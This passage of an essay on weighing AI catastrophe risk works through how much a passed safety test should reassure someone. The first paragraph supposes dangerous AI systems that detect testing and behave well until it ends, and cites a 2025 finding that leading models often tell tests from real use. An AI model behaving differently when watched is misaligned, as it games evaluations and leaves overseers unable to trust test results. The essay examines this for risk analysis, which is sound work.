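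Tests have a related weakness. Suppose a test catches 70 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones. If the fearful person starts at 10 per cent and the system passes, she should fall to about 3.4 per cent. That is still above her threshold of 1.1 per cent, so her vote should not change. Now suppose that dangerous systems can detect when they are being tested and behave well until the test ends. They then pass as often as safe ones, so a pass should leave her at 10 per cent. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish a test from real use.

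The doubter can fairly object that a danger which leaves no trace until it is too late could justify almost any precaution. If no observation would count against a fear, no one can find out that it is mistaken, and people could make the same argument about genetically modified crops or particle accelerators. The fearful person's best answer is to say what would reassure her. For example, methods for reading a model's internal workings could show that it was not hiding anything, or systems deliberately given bad goals could repeatedly fail to fool their examiners in tests. The two of them would then have something to test, though by her own account it might take years.

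Even a clear warning helps only if there is time to act on it. Some of the institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, which was one reason they disagreed with the more pessimistic forecasters. Their argument assumes that governments would have enough time between the warning and the disaster to pass a law, agree on it with rival countries and build the means to enforce it. "Pacing the Frontier" asked for help building the means of enforcement before anyone needed them. A doubter who accepts a conditional rule has a reason to support that preparation too, provided it is cheap, because without it he may be unable to keep his promise to act on a bad test result.
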